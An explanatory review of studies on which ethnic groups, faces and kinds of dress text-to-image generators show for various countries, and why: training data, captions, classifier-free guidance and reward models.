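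The gap was widest in Oceania. When the University of Washington (2023) announced the study, it published four pictures each for Oceania, Australia, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea. Only the people from Papua New Guinea had dark skin. Ghosh and Caliskan call this an erasure of Indigenous peoples. More than half of the region's people live in Australia, where Indigenous people are a small minority, so Ghosh and Caliskan are wrong to say that Indigenous peoples are the majority in Oceania as a whole. But the finding doesn't depend on that claim. About a fifth of the region's people live in Papua New Guinea, so a representative set of 50 pictures of "a person from Oceania" would include about ten people from there.

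The evidence for the United States is weaker. Ghosh and Caliskan found no Indigenous people in their pictures of Americans, but 50 people drawn at random from the US population would also include none 22 to 58% of the time, depending on which census share is right. The study has no group shares that could show whether the image generator underrepresents Indigenous people.

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries, recruited through two crowdwork platforms, to rate how well generated pictures reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Each participant saw 80 pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a road and a wedding. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 made the pictures, and half of the prompts named the participant's country.

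| Country | Mean rating, no country named | Mean rating, country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| Brazil | 2.69 | 3.70 |
| Australia | 2.26 | 3.35 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Without a country name, only the United States and India scored above 3. Naming the country raised scores everywhere, with the mean rating rising by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. South Africa gained only about half a point and remained below the average. This may be because living conditions in South Africa vary so much that a picture of a "typical" house resembles few people's surroundings, but the study had about 20 participants per country, too few to test this.

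Ratings for the unspecified pictures tended to be higher in countries with larger populations (a correlation of 0.64), but did not vary with income per person. The researchers suggest that populous countries may contribute more training pictures. The ratings cover objects and scenery, so they don't show which of a country's people appear. A national average can also hide a minority whose surroundings never appear in the pictures.

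### Australia

The Australian study by Leaver and Srdarov looked directly at people. In May 2024 they entered 55 prompts into Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney. They kept the prompts as short as possible, left the default settings alone and saved the first picture or pictures each tool returned. The tools refused some prompts, especially those containing "child" or "children". They collected about 700 pictures, which Leaver and Srdarov describe as full of clichés such as red dirt, the outback and Uluru, the sandstone landmark in central Australia.

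Besides being white and suburban, the "typical Australian family" had a mother and a father. "An Australian mother" was usually a blonde white woman in neutral colours, holding a baby at home. The fathers were all white too, but they were more often outdoors, playing with children or holding wildlife. One held an iguana, which isn't native to Australia.

The other four tools showed mostly white mothers, but Firefly showed only Asian women, outside the home and sometimes with no visible link to motherhood. If the five tools had contributed equally, the combined pictures of mothers would have been about four-fifths white and one-fifth Asian. That is fairly close to the real proportions of those two groups in Australia, but no single tool produced that mix.

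No First Nations mothers appeared unless the prompt asked for them. This is weaker evidence of erasure than it sounds, because 700 pictures for 55 prompts is only about 13 per prompt. First Nations people are about 4% of Australia's population, so a generator that matched the population would produce none in a set of 13 more often than not. The all-white fathers are harder to explain by chance. Even if three-quarters of Australian fathers were white, a generator that matched the population would produce 13 white fathers out of 13 only about once in 40 tries.

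When prompts did ask for "typical Aboriginal Australian families", the pictures relied on racist ideas of "wild" and "uncivilised" people, which is partly why Leaver and Srdarov chose not to publish them. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI drew a brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool, but for "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. All five tools made a similar distinction, although most First Nations Australians live in cities and towns.

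On 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Leaver and Srdarov tried the two house prompts again in ChatGPT. The first produced a realistic red-brick suburban house, and the second produced a cartoonish hut in the outback with dot painting in the sky. They generated only one picture per prompt, so the test shows that the newer system could still produce the old contrast, but not how often it did. Leaver and Srdarov did not report repeating the family prompts, so the recheck provides no evidence about whether the typical family was still white.

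### India

Researchers have looked at differences of caste, religion and region in India. Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, once called "untouchables", at the bottom. Caste isn't visible in a person's face, so auditors can't count castes in a set of portraits the way they count perceived race.

Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 pictures of "a person from India" and 100 for each of several castes, then compared whole pictures. The pictures of "a person from India" had a similarity of 0.77 to those of a "high-caste" person and 0.76 to those of a Brahmin, but only 0.63 to those of a "low-caste" person and 0.37 to those of a Dalit.

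The score for Dalits exaggerates how different the people look. The prompt asked for one person, but 81% of the pictures for Dalits showed groups, often at what looked like a protest. A crowd will score low against a portrait whatever the faces look like. Backgrounds probably also affected the other scores, since the default and high-caste pictures had plain or blurred backgrounds, while the low-caste ones often had farmland or mud houses.

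The scores therefore indicate that the default Indian lacked the signs of poverty that the generator added when a prompt specified a low caste, but they can't establish that the default was a Brahmin. The same contrast appeared when Ghosh asked for people at work. The default Indian usually sat at a desk. In 400 pictures for "low-caste", Shudra, Dalit and Adivasi (Indigenous) people, the workers laid bricks, carried loads or swept streets, and none used a laptop or wrote in a notebook.

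A newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, produced similar contrasts when the prompts gave only names. For *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) used it in December 2025 to make 1,536 pictures of people with 16 Indian names, alone or in pairs, doing things such as eating, studying or working. A woman with an upper-caste name smiled on a clean street, while a man with a lower-caste name swept a dirty one. Another picture included a banner that marked the neighbourhood as a colony for a lower-caste community. The researchers interpreted the pictures in depth but didn't report how often each pattern occurred, so these examples could be typical or the most striking.

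Singh and colleagues also noticed Hindu gods in the backgrounds of homes, schools and workplaces when the prompts had nothing to do with religion. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so an accurate generator would often draw Hindu homes. Without a count, we can't tell whether Muslims, Christians and Sikhs appeared too rarely.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo overrepresented Hindus in stories about rituals set in four Indian states. Asking for diversity made little difference in three of the states. In the fourth, Odisha, it mostly added tribal religions rather than Islam. Mismatches also appear outside India. In *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), six language models invented characters in 12 places, and the characters' demographic mix differed from that of the resident population by 0.51 to 0.61 on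 a scale from 0 to 1. These results could matter for images when a language model rewrites the prompt, but a skew in stories may not carry over to pictures.

Evidence about India's regions is also indirect, because it comes from models that match pictures with text. *IndicFairFace* (2026) had such models rank a collection of Indian faces by how well they matched the word "Indian". For most of the models, five states and territories, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, supplied 45 to 50% of the top 500 faces. If all 36 states and territories had been equally likely, five would have supplied about 14%. Several northeastern states, such as Nagaland and Mizoram, appeared only one to three times per model.

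Language models have a different regional default. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), when a question about Indian customs didn't specify a region, the models chose answers from central India 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected and also favoured the north. They didn't favour the south, although Tamil Nadu, in the far south, was among the leading states for faces. An image generator could inherit either pattern, or neither.

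Prompts that named an Indian place didn't always produce Indian people. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study with focus groups in South Asia, describes a generated street scene of Varanasi, India, that included white-skinned children. This is a single example from an early model, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

### Countries without counts

Nobody appears to have published counts of the ethnic groups in generated pictures of people from Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, South Africa or Nigeria. The evidence for Singapore is only anecdotal. In *This is what AI thinks Singaporeans look and behave like*, the news site Coconuts describes four pictures of a "Singaporean man" that a Reddit user made with DALL-E. All four men were Chinese. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a generator that matched the population would produce four Chinese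 men in nearly a third of sets of four.

Coconuts' own experiment with Midjourney is more suggestive. The site tried prompts for a Singaporean man, woman, child, couple and family, but remarks that the non-Chinese population "finally" appeared for the prompt "Singaporean culture". That picture also contained kimonos and a boy in a feathered headdress. If a larger test found the same pattern, it would mean that Midjourney shows minorities as part of a cultural display but not as ordinary Singaporeans.

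The evidence for Brazil is just as thin. *Illustrating Classic Brazilian Books using a Text-To-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) mentions that the generator tended to draw white characters, but gives no count. The prompt the paper quotes for a picture of a grandmother and her grandson doesn't mention Brazil, so the result may reflect the generator's default rather than how it depicts Brazilians.

Properly counting who appears in generated pictures of Brazil would require different categories from those in American audits. In Brazil's 2022 census, about 45% of people described themselves as *pardo* (brown or mixed), 44% as white and 10% as Black. A classifier with a "Hispanic/Latino" label might apply it to many people in all three groups. The pictures could then seem to match the population even if nearly everyone in them were white.

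The difficulty is even greater in Nigeria. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo people would all fall under "Black", and the country's last census, in 2006, didn't ask about ethnicity or religion. Seo and colleagues found that pictures of Nigeria and Kenya were unusually similar, with a score of 0.864, and that some pictures of Nigeria showed safari scenes that belong in East Africa. These findings suggest that the generators blur the differences between countries, but the available studies don't measure which Nigerians appear.

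South Africa would be easier to audit. Its 2022 census recorded about 81% of people as Black African, 8% as Coloured (a South African category for people of mixed and other ancestries), 7% as white and 3% as Indian or Asian. Existing classifiers would be unreliable for the Coloured group, but they could still detect whether a generator showed far too many white people. Malaysia and Indonesia also publish census figures for ethnicity, although an auditor would need raters who know the local groups.

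### What newer models have changed

Among these countries, only the United States has a study that counts the groups shown in recent models' images and compares them with the population. Mucher and colleagues tested three generators, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a successor to the model Ghosh and Caliskan used, was furthest from the census. Its images were still far from matching the population, but Ghosh and Caliskan didn't count groups, so it isn't possible to tell whether the newer model came closer than its predecessor.

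Progress is also hard to judge elsewhere, because the newer studies used different prompts and methods from the older ones. Singh and colleagues found that a widely used model still produced caste stereotypes in December 2025, but their results can't show whether such stereotypes had become rarer since Ghosh tested Stable Diffusion nearly two years earlier. Repeating an old test exactly would be cheap. Singh and colleagues paid about four cents per picture, so 50 new pictures of "a person from Oceania" would cost around two dollars.

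## Are people from one group made to look alike?

An image generator can show every group in the right proportion and still make the members of each group look alike. If its pictures of London included the right number of Middle Eastern men but gave all of them beards and long robes, the pictures would be misleading, because many Middle Eastern men in London shave and wear jeans.

### Faces in Stable Diffusion XL

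In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) measured how alike people of the same race look in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, a model released in 2023. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six races: Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and white. They used a face-recognition network to turn each face into an embedding, then averaged each picture's cosine similarity to all the others of the same race.

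White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least, with a mean similarity of 0.61. In a small sample the researchers inspected by eye, the Middle Eastern men were all bearded and brown-skinned. The women had almost identical skin tones and all seemed to be wearing traditional clothes.

The team's race classifier provides another hint that the generated people were unusually typical of their groups. It correctly classified 78% of the faces in a collection of real photographs and 88% of the faces from Stable Diffusion XL. Only Latino faces were harder to classify when generated. Some of the improvement is probably due to the prompts, which asked for sharp, front-facing close-ups.

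To make the faces more varied, the team retrained the model on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Mean similarity fell for every race, and it fell furthest for Middle Eastern faces, from 0.61 to 0.41. For Latino faces it fell from 0.54 to 0.39. The classifier had found only about 1,550 Middle Eastern faces among the portraits, fewer than for any other group, so a large improvement didn't require a huge new collection. (The same study describes a separate retrained model that equalises the shares of the groups.)

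AlDahoul and colleagues give no score for photographs of real people, so it is unclear whether 0.41 is realistic. Without that comparison, the ranking of the races is also open to doubt, because face-recognition networks are often worse at telling people apart if their group was scarce in the training photographs. Such a network could score non-white faces as more alike even if the generator had made every group equally varied.

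### Newer generators and real faces

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) makes the missing comparison for newer generators, using both generated and real faces to test software that judges whether two photographs show the same person. The software ranked the groups by how alike their faces were, and the order was much the same for generated and real faces. Some of the ranking therefore comes from the software, or from real differences in how varied the groups are. But the generated faces were more alike than the real ones, and the difference was about twice as large for non-white groups as for white groups.

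That ratio depends on the generator. It was 2.2 for faces from a Qwen model but only 1.1 for FLUX.2 klein, from Black Forest Labs. However, FLUX.2 klein's faces were less varied overall. The average similarity between two different people was 0.33 in its pictures, compared with 0.15 in Qwen's, and 40% of its faces were near-duplicates. Its ratio was low because it made everyone look alike to about the same degree. An auditor who checked only the gap between groups would therefore choose FLUX.2 klein, despite its more repetitive faces.

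With another model, Z-Image-Turbo, the researchers had to discard 70% of the West African faces as near-duplicates, but only 26% of the Northern European ones.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, an audit of American places, jobs and names, also found that Black people looked the most alike in all three generators it tested. Imagen 4 Fast made very few pictures of Black people, though, and these may look alike partly because most of them came from a few prompts. The audit had no Middle Eastern category, so it can't confirm what AlDahoul and colleagues found for that group.

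### What viewers conclude from six pictures

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether repetitive pictures change what people believe. They ran four online experiments with native English speakers living in the US. Each participant saw either a varied or an unvaried set of six pictures, answered questions about each person's appearance, and then estimated how common a trait was.

| Final question | Unvaried set | Varied set |
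|---|---|---|
| What percentage of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are white? | Six white people | One person from each of six races |
| What percentage of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? | Six men | Three men and three women |
| What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair |
| What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with covered hair | Three women with covered hair and three without |

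The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For comparison, another 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

Participants who saw the varied sets gave lower estimates on all four questions than people who saw no pictures, which the researchers call a reduction in bias. The unvaried sets increased bias on the questions about men in the occupations, beards and head coverings, but had no detectable effect on the estimated share of white workers. Whether participants thought the pictures came from AI or from an artist also made no detectable difference. But the researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

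A lower estimate is not always more accurate. Most American dietitians and journalists are white, but only one in six people in the varied sets for those occupations was white. Participants who treated the pictures as a fair sample could have ended up further from the truth. There is no census of beards to check those answers against. The experiments are therefore better evidence that pictures can shift people's estimates than that varied pictures make those estimates more accurate.

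That evidence is fairly strong for effects right after viewing. The researchers assigned participants to the sets at random and registered their plans in advance, and everyone who saw pictures did the same task. The comparison with people who saw nothing is a little weaker, because looking at pictures and answering questions about them might itself affect the answers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* dealt with this by showing its control group abstract fractal images instead of AI-generated images of financial managers.

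A single short exposure can't show much about everyday life. Participants had to describe the facial hair of six men immediately before estimating how many Middle Eastern men have beards, which made the beards hard to ignore. Someone who glances at one such picture beside a news story would probably be affected less. AlDahoul and colleagues expect the effect to grow as AI-generated images spread. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test repeated exposure. They also didn't test whether the changed estimates lasted until the next day or influenced how participants treated anyone.

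Some of the unvaried sets were also more extreme than the generator's usual output. Stable Diffusion XL drew chefs as white 61% of the time, so only about one in 20 sets of six chefs would be all white. It drew dietitians as white 88% of the time, so nearly half of all sets of six dietitians would be.

### Traditional dress as a national emblem

Clothing can be as repetitive as faces. If a prompt names a country, a generator may dress people in a costume that foreigners associate with that country. Traditional attire appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures in Alsudais's study of 206 nationalities, but the rate depended heavily on the activity shown. Two of the activities were sports, and for these Alsudais also recorded clothing impractical for exercise, including suits.

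| Activity | Traditional attire | Impractical clothing |
|---|---|---|
| A couple cooking at home | 44.7% | not recorded |
| A group drinking coffee at a coffee shop | 42.5% | not recorded |
| A group playing soccer in a park | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| A group jogging | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| A person working from home on a laptop | 12.1% | not recorded |

The laptop pictures may have the lowest rate partly because each showed one person, often only from the waist up. A soccer picture got the label if even one spectator wore traditional clothes.

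The newer model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, showed people in clothes impractical for sport in 18.2% of pictures, compared with 13.6% for DALL-E 3. Its cooking pictures for the Middle East and North Africa were especially uniform, with traditional attire for 19 of the 21 countries. Across both models, South Asia had the second-highest regional rate of traditional attire, at 65.0%, after the Middle East and North Africa. Traditional attire was also more common for poor countries, appearing in 53.3% of pictures for those the World Bank classes as low-income.

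These figures aren't error rates, because Alsudais counted any clothing that looked traditional, even if it belonged to a neighbouring country, and didn't compare the pictures with what people in each country wear. Each model produced only five pictures per country, so the data support conclusions about regions better than about single countries. The data also don't show which group's traditional dress appears. In Mexico, for example, the sombrero comes from a rural and ranching tradition, while the country's many Indigenous peoples have their own clothing. A generator that puts every Mexican in a sombrero makes individuals look alike and hides the differences between groups.

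Automatic scoring could make the problem harder to notice. Developers and researchers often use software to rate how well a picture matches its prompt. Alsudais tried three such scorers: CLIP; ALIGN, a similar model; and GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model that can also examine pictures. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional attire, although the prompts hadn't asked for it.

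| Scorer | Pictures with traditional attire | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ALIGN | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 74.4 |

When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text and scored the same pictures again, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored the pictures without traditional attire higher, while CLIP still scored the traditional ones slightly higher. The name probably matters because a scorer can match a robe and a headdress with the words "from Oman", but not a couple in T-shirts in an ordinary kitchen.

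The differences were small to moderate. The two sets of pictures came largely from different countries, so the scores may also differ because some country names are easier to match than others. A cleaner test would compare two pictures of the same Omani couple that differ only in their clothes. Still, ranking generators by these scores could reward the ones that use the most costumes.

### Clothes that stay the same whatever people do

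A picture of someone wearing a robe in a coffee shop may be accurate, but it is more suspicious if the same robe also appears in pictures of a hike, a flight and a tennis match. Ghosh and colleagues measured this persistence in their study of exoticism. They used CLIP similarity to compare Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "a person from" a country with its pictures of such a person doing various activities. A high score means that the picture stayed much the same when the activity was added.

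The average score was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, at 0.88, and Colombia the lowest of the 13, at 0.63. The pictures showed Americans and Britons cooking in aprons, playing golf in polo shirts and hiking with trekking poles. They showed Mexicans wearing sombreros while playing soccer, cooking and going to work.

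The scores for the two sets of countries overlap for some activities. Pictures of Colombians on a flight scored 0.46, below the 0.52 for pictures of Australians cooking. A repeated background could also raise a CLIP score. The precision of the averages is uncertain because the main text reports 25 pictures per prompt, but an appendix to the full version by Ghosh and colleagues reports two.

The scores fit the pictures that Ghosh and colleagues describe, but Alsudais's results suggest that "whatever people do" is too strong for the models in that study. Traditional attire was less than half as common among joggers as among people drinking coffee, and the rates would have been about the same if the activity had no effect on clothing.

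When a prompt names a minority, an image generator can dress the person in a costume even if the activity calls for different clothes. In Ghosh and colleagues' images of Indian surgeons, a Hindu man wore a scrub cap, but a Muslim man wore a religious skullcap. A Muslim bowler on the national cricket team was also shown in a skullcap, although many Muslims have bowled for India without one. People from India's northeastern states often appeared in red, whether they were giving a university lecture or running a shop. The researchers chose these pictures as striking examples and didn't count how often each pattern occurred.

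Ghosh and colleagues contrast their results with six pictures from Kalaido.ai, an Indian-built generator that accepts prompts in English and 17 Indian languages. The pictures show an Indian man at home and on a hike, and an Indian woman cooking, flying and playing soccer. The researchers consider them free of exoticism and argue that tools built with local training data and annotators can avoid the stereotypes.

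Six pictures without similarity scores are weak support for that argument. They can't show how Kalaido.ai usually depicts Indians, or whether local data causes any difference. Running the study's Indian prompts on Kalaido.ai and scoring the results in the same way would allow a comparison with Stable Diffusion XL's score of 0.70 for India.

### Māori in New Zealand's past

A generator can also repeat the same historical image of a people. In *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, Hellmann (2025) reports asking OpenAI's Sora for scenes from New Zealand between the 1700s and the 1860s. He kept the prompts open-ended to reveal the model's defaults, and the same prompt repeatedly produced nearly identical pictures.

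For "New Zealand in the 1700s", Sora drew a steep, forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori, the country's Indigenous people, as decorative figures. It showed no food gardens or *pā*, the fortified settlements that Māori built. Hellmann compares the scene to 19th-century colonial landscape paintings, which made the country look like unclaimed wilderness and so helped justify taking it.

For "a Māori in the 1860s", Sora produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak. It resembled the small portraits of that period, which European photographers usually staged with their own props. In the 1860s, many Māori were fighting colonial forces or organising politically to keep their land, but the portrait shows none of this.

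Both pictures could be accurate in their details, since New Zealand had forested valleys and Māori men did pose in cloaks. The narrowing comes from repetition and from what the pictures leave out, so checking each object for accuracy would not reveal it. Hellmann argues that scenes of peaceful, passive Māori make present-day claims for land and self-government seem less urgent. He doesn't report an experiment on viewers, so the size of any effect is unknown.

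The evidence for the landscape is more convincing than that for the portrait. A prompt for one person in the 1860s is likely to produce a studio photograph, because most photographs of individuals from that time were taken in studios. Hellmann doesn't mention trying "a settler in the 1860s". If that prompt also produced a sepia portrait, the pose would reflect the period more than the model's treatment of Māori.

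### Where traditional dress belongs

Some of the clothing in the generated images is what people in those places wear. Sudan had one of the highest persistence scores, 0.81, because people appeared in white robes and turbans for every activity. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these clothes are common there, partly because of the heat and religion, but note that Sudanese people also wear other clothes. In the Gulf states, many men wear long robes to offices and coffee shops, so a high rate of robes in images of those places may be accurate.

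Whether an image shows realistic dress can depend on the details of a garment. The full version of the exoticism study describes Egyptians in pharaohs' headcloths, but in the conference version, Ghosh and colleagues call some of the same headgear turbans, which many men in rural southern Egypt do wear. A classifier that recorded only "traditional headgear" would not distinguish between the two.

People may also want to see traditional dress, especially in pictures of weddings, festivals and ceremonies. Māori students often wear cloaks when they graduate, and a generator that avoided cloaks would leave out something many of them are proud of. Hellmann notes that some social media users already use AI to picture history from a Māori perspective.

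An auditor could test whether a generator shows what people actually wear or puts everyone in national costume by comparing its pictures with photographs of people doing the same activity in the same country. For instance, if a third of the people in photographs of Omani coffee shops wore Western clothes, a generator that put every customer in a robe would leave out that third, even if it drew each robe correctly.

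## Why do generators settle on one group?

A generator might put every customer of an Omani coffee shop in a robe for several reasons. Its training photographs might show mostly robes, or its way of drawing might exaggerate whatever is common in those photographs. Its developer might have tuned it to produce pictures that score well, or a language model might have added the robe to the prompt. The same explanations apply to whose faces appear. Researchers have tested all four, though most of the experiments on faces used prompts about occupations rather than places.

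### Who is in the training pictures

The obvious explanation is that generators learn from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and most people in those pictures belong to one group. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) examined part of Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web pictures. Crowdworkers labeled 35,347 people in it and perceived 62.5% of them as white. No other group made up more than 10%. White men appeared 13,651 times and Black women 823 times.

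AlDahoul and colleagues found almost the same share in LAION-5B, a much larger collection that they take to be the training set of Stable Diffusion XL. Their classifier labelled 63% of 88,714 faces as white. When they asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, 47% of the pictures showed a white person, a smaller share than if the generator had simply reproduced its data. Another 33% showed a Black person, 5% an Indian person and 3% an Asian person. Gender shifted as well, from an even split in the training faces to 65% men in the output.

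The training data alone therefore don't explain who appears. Nor did the generator simply exaggerate the largest group, since the white share fell.

The comparison is rough, however. The sample came from high-resolution pictures whose captions included words such as "face", "woman" or "child", so it may not resemble the pictures the generator associates with "a photo of a person". If the developer filtered LAION-5B or added other pictures to it, the 63% might not describe the actual training set either.

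Captions could skew the result even if the photographs were representative. People tend to mention a characteristic when it differs from what they assume, which linguists call *markedness*. A caption might describe a white man as "a man" but a Black man as "a Black man".

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 photographs from the imaginary island match its population, so 400 show W and 600 show other groups. If captions name the group for 5% of the pictures of W and 60% of the others, 620 captions name no group, and 380 of those describe pictures of W. A generator that learned from those 620 captions would associate "an islander" with W 61% of the time, although W appears in only 40% of the photographs. To test this idea, researchers would need to count how often real captions name the group shown, for each group.

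Automatic processing can also change what a word refers to. Garcia and colleagues point out that Google replaced names with general terms in its collection, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". A generator trained on such captions would learn what an actor looks like partly from the actors web pages name most often.

Some countries also appear less often on the web than others. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested whether this leads to more stereotyped pictures. They generated 2,000 pictures each of Iranians, Mexicans and Indians with three models, and measured how much more common features such as beards were in the pictures than in estimates for the real population. Stable Diffusion 3 put turbans on 69% of Iranians, compared with an estimated 0.2% in reality. On average, the excess was highest for Iran, which has the fewest internet users of the three countries,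 and lowest for India, which has the most.

Three countries are too few to establish a trend, and some of the estimated real rates are hard to believe. Dehdashtian and colleagues assume, for example, that half of all Mexicans wear sombreros. FLUX.1 drew sombreros in 59% of its pictures of Mexicans, so this counted as an excess of only 9 percentage points. A realistic rate would raise Mexico's score considerably.

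Local training data might also explain why the Chinese model Hunyuan-DiT drew mostly Asian faces, although Kolors, another Chinese model, drew mostly white ones.

The text encoder can pick up associations from the data. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* reports such associations in CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. CLIP placed pictures of men closer to science, engineering and careers, and pictures of women closer to the arts, caregiving and family. The effect sizes were about 0.6 for men versus women, and between 1.0 and 1.6 for white men versus Black women. This evidence is indirect because the test used CLIP's image embeddings, while Stable Diffusion uses its text embeddings. The test also covered occupations rather than places.

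### How guidance exaggerates differences

With *classifier-free guidance*, a diffusion model makes two predictions of the noise to remove at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number w is the strength of the guidance. At a strength of 1, the result is just the prediction with the prompt. Higher values usually improve image quality and the match to the prompt but reduce variety. The default strength is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2.

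In an idealised model, guidance changes the share of each group as follows:

new share ∝ (share under the prompt)^w × (share without the prompt)^(1 − w)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose three groups, P, Q and R, have shares of 60, 25 and 15% under the prompt and equal shares without it. The second factor is then the same for every group, so a guidance strength of 3 cubes the first. The cubes are 0.216, 0.016 and 0.003, and dividing each by their sum gives about 92, 7 and 1%, so P goes from a moderate majority to nearly all of the pictures.

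The largest group doesn't always gain, though. The effect of guidance on a group's share depends on how much more common the group is with the prompt than without it. In the last column of the table, P has a majority with the prompt but is even more common without it, so guidance reduces its share.

| Group | Share under the prompt | Share after guidance, if all groups are equal without the prompt | Share after guidance, if P, Q and R have 80, 10 and 10% without the prompt |
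|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 92% | 15% |
| Q | 25% | 7% | 70% |
| R | 15% | 1% | 15% |

This might be one reason Stable Diffusion XL drew white people less often than they appear in LAION-5B, but AlDahoul and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Real samplers follow the formula only roughly. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that the formula depends on an idealised interpretation of the model's predictions. It also treats every picture of a group as an equally good match for the prompt. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default strength of 7.5, the formula would give P more than 99% of the pictures in the first example, but experiments have found much smaller shifts.

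Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, first tested guidance on a small model whose training data they controlled. The training images were handwritten digits in red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the model's colour shares were within about two percentage points of those in the data. The gap grew as they increased the guidance, and about two-thirds of the change happened between the two lowest strengths. In this simple case, the colour shares came from the training data, and guidance caused most of the distortion.

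The researchers then generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance strengths. In FLUX.2, the share of women differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the strengths that produced the most and the fewest women. For race in Stable Diffusion 3, the average total variation distance between the two most different strengths was 0.20, which is equivalent to changing the race of about one person in five. Chance probably accounts for some of this difference, because the figure uses the largest of several distances between fairly small sets of pictures.

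As the formula predicts, stronger guidance did not always increase the largest racial group's share. That share rose among authors but fell among singers and scientists. Among photographers, two groups' shares rose.

The results for gender provide a better test of the formula. If guidance always favoured the majority, the share of women would rise in occupations where it started above 50% and fall in the others. In FLUX.2, the dividing line was 63%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the prediction without a prompt, which they infer leans towards women. When they shifted that prediction towards men, the line moved to 50%. In Stable Diffusion 3, it moved from 61% to 52%.

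Guidance is only part of the explanation. In a version of the test with four wordings per occupation, Stable Diffusion 3's share of women was on average 38.8 percentage points from an even split, but varied by only 9.9 points across the guidance strengths. The tests left out the lowest strengths, where image quality suffers, so the full effect of guidance may be larger. The models tested were all diffusion models, so the findings may not apply to autoregressive generators such as OpenAI's 4o image model.

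To measure the largest gap across five guidance strengths to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 1,060 pictures at each strength, or 5,300 for a single prompt. These figures use Rahman and colleagues' error bound. Rahman and colleagues are developing a statistical model that predicts the results from fewer runs.

Guidance could also help explain repetitive costumes. In the idealised model, it favours pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess, and a pharaoh's headcloth makes "Egypt" easier to guess than a T-shirt does. Kim and colleagues didn't test clothing, but Dehdashtian and colleagues studied when such features appear. In one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian person, the beard and old age formed within the first three steps. Their estimates of the finished picture from the first step showed a turban and a beard even when the final picture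 had neither. At that point the image is still almost pure noise, so the model's estimate is close to an average of the pictures that fit the prompt.

### Tuning on human preference

Developers often improve a generator with a *reward model*, software that scores pictures. Some are trained on people's choices between pictures, while others measure how well a picture matches its prompt. Developers use the scores to adjust the generator, filter its training data or choose the best of several drafts.

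Even the last of these uses could narrow a population. Suppose a faithful generator makes four drafts for each request for an islander, and the reward model always gives W the highest score. W is 40% of the population, but about 87% of sets of four would contain at least one W, so about 87% of the final pictures would show W.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, a study from April, tested whether real reward models have such preferences. They began with prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", and searched for starting noise that would produce a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman. Then they adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the picture's score, leaving the prompt and the generator unchanged. If the score depended only on quality, the doctor's apparent race should have stayed the same. Instead, many people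 became white:

| Reward model | What it learned from | Non-white people who became white |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preferences | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | Human preferences | 76.1% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures and texts | 36.2% |

People who were white at the start nearly always stayed white. These figures are averages over three fast generators.

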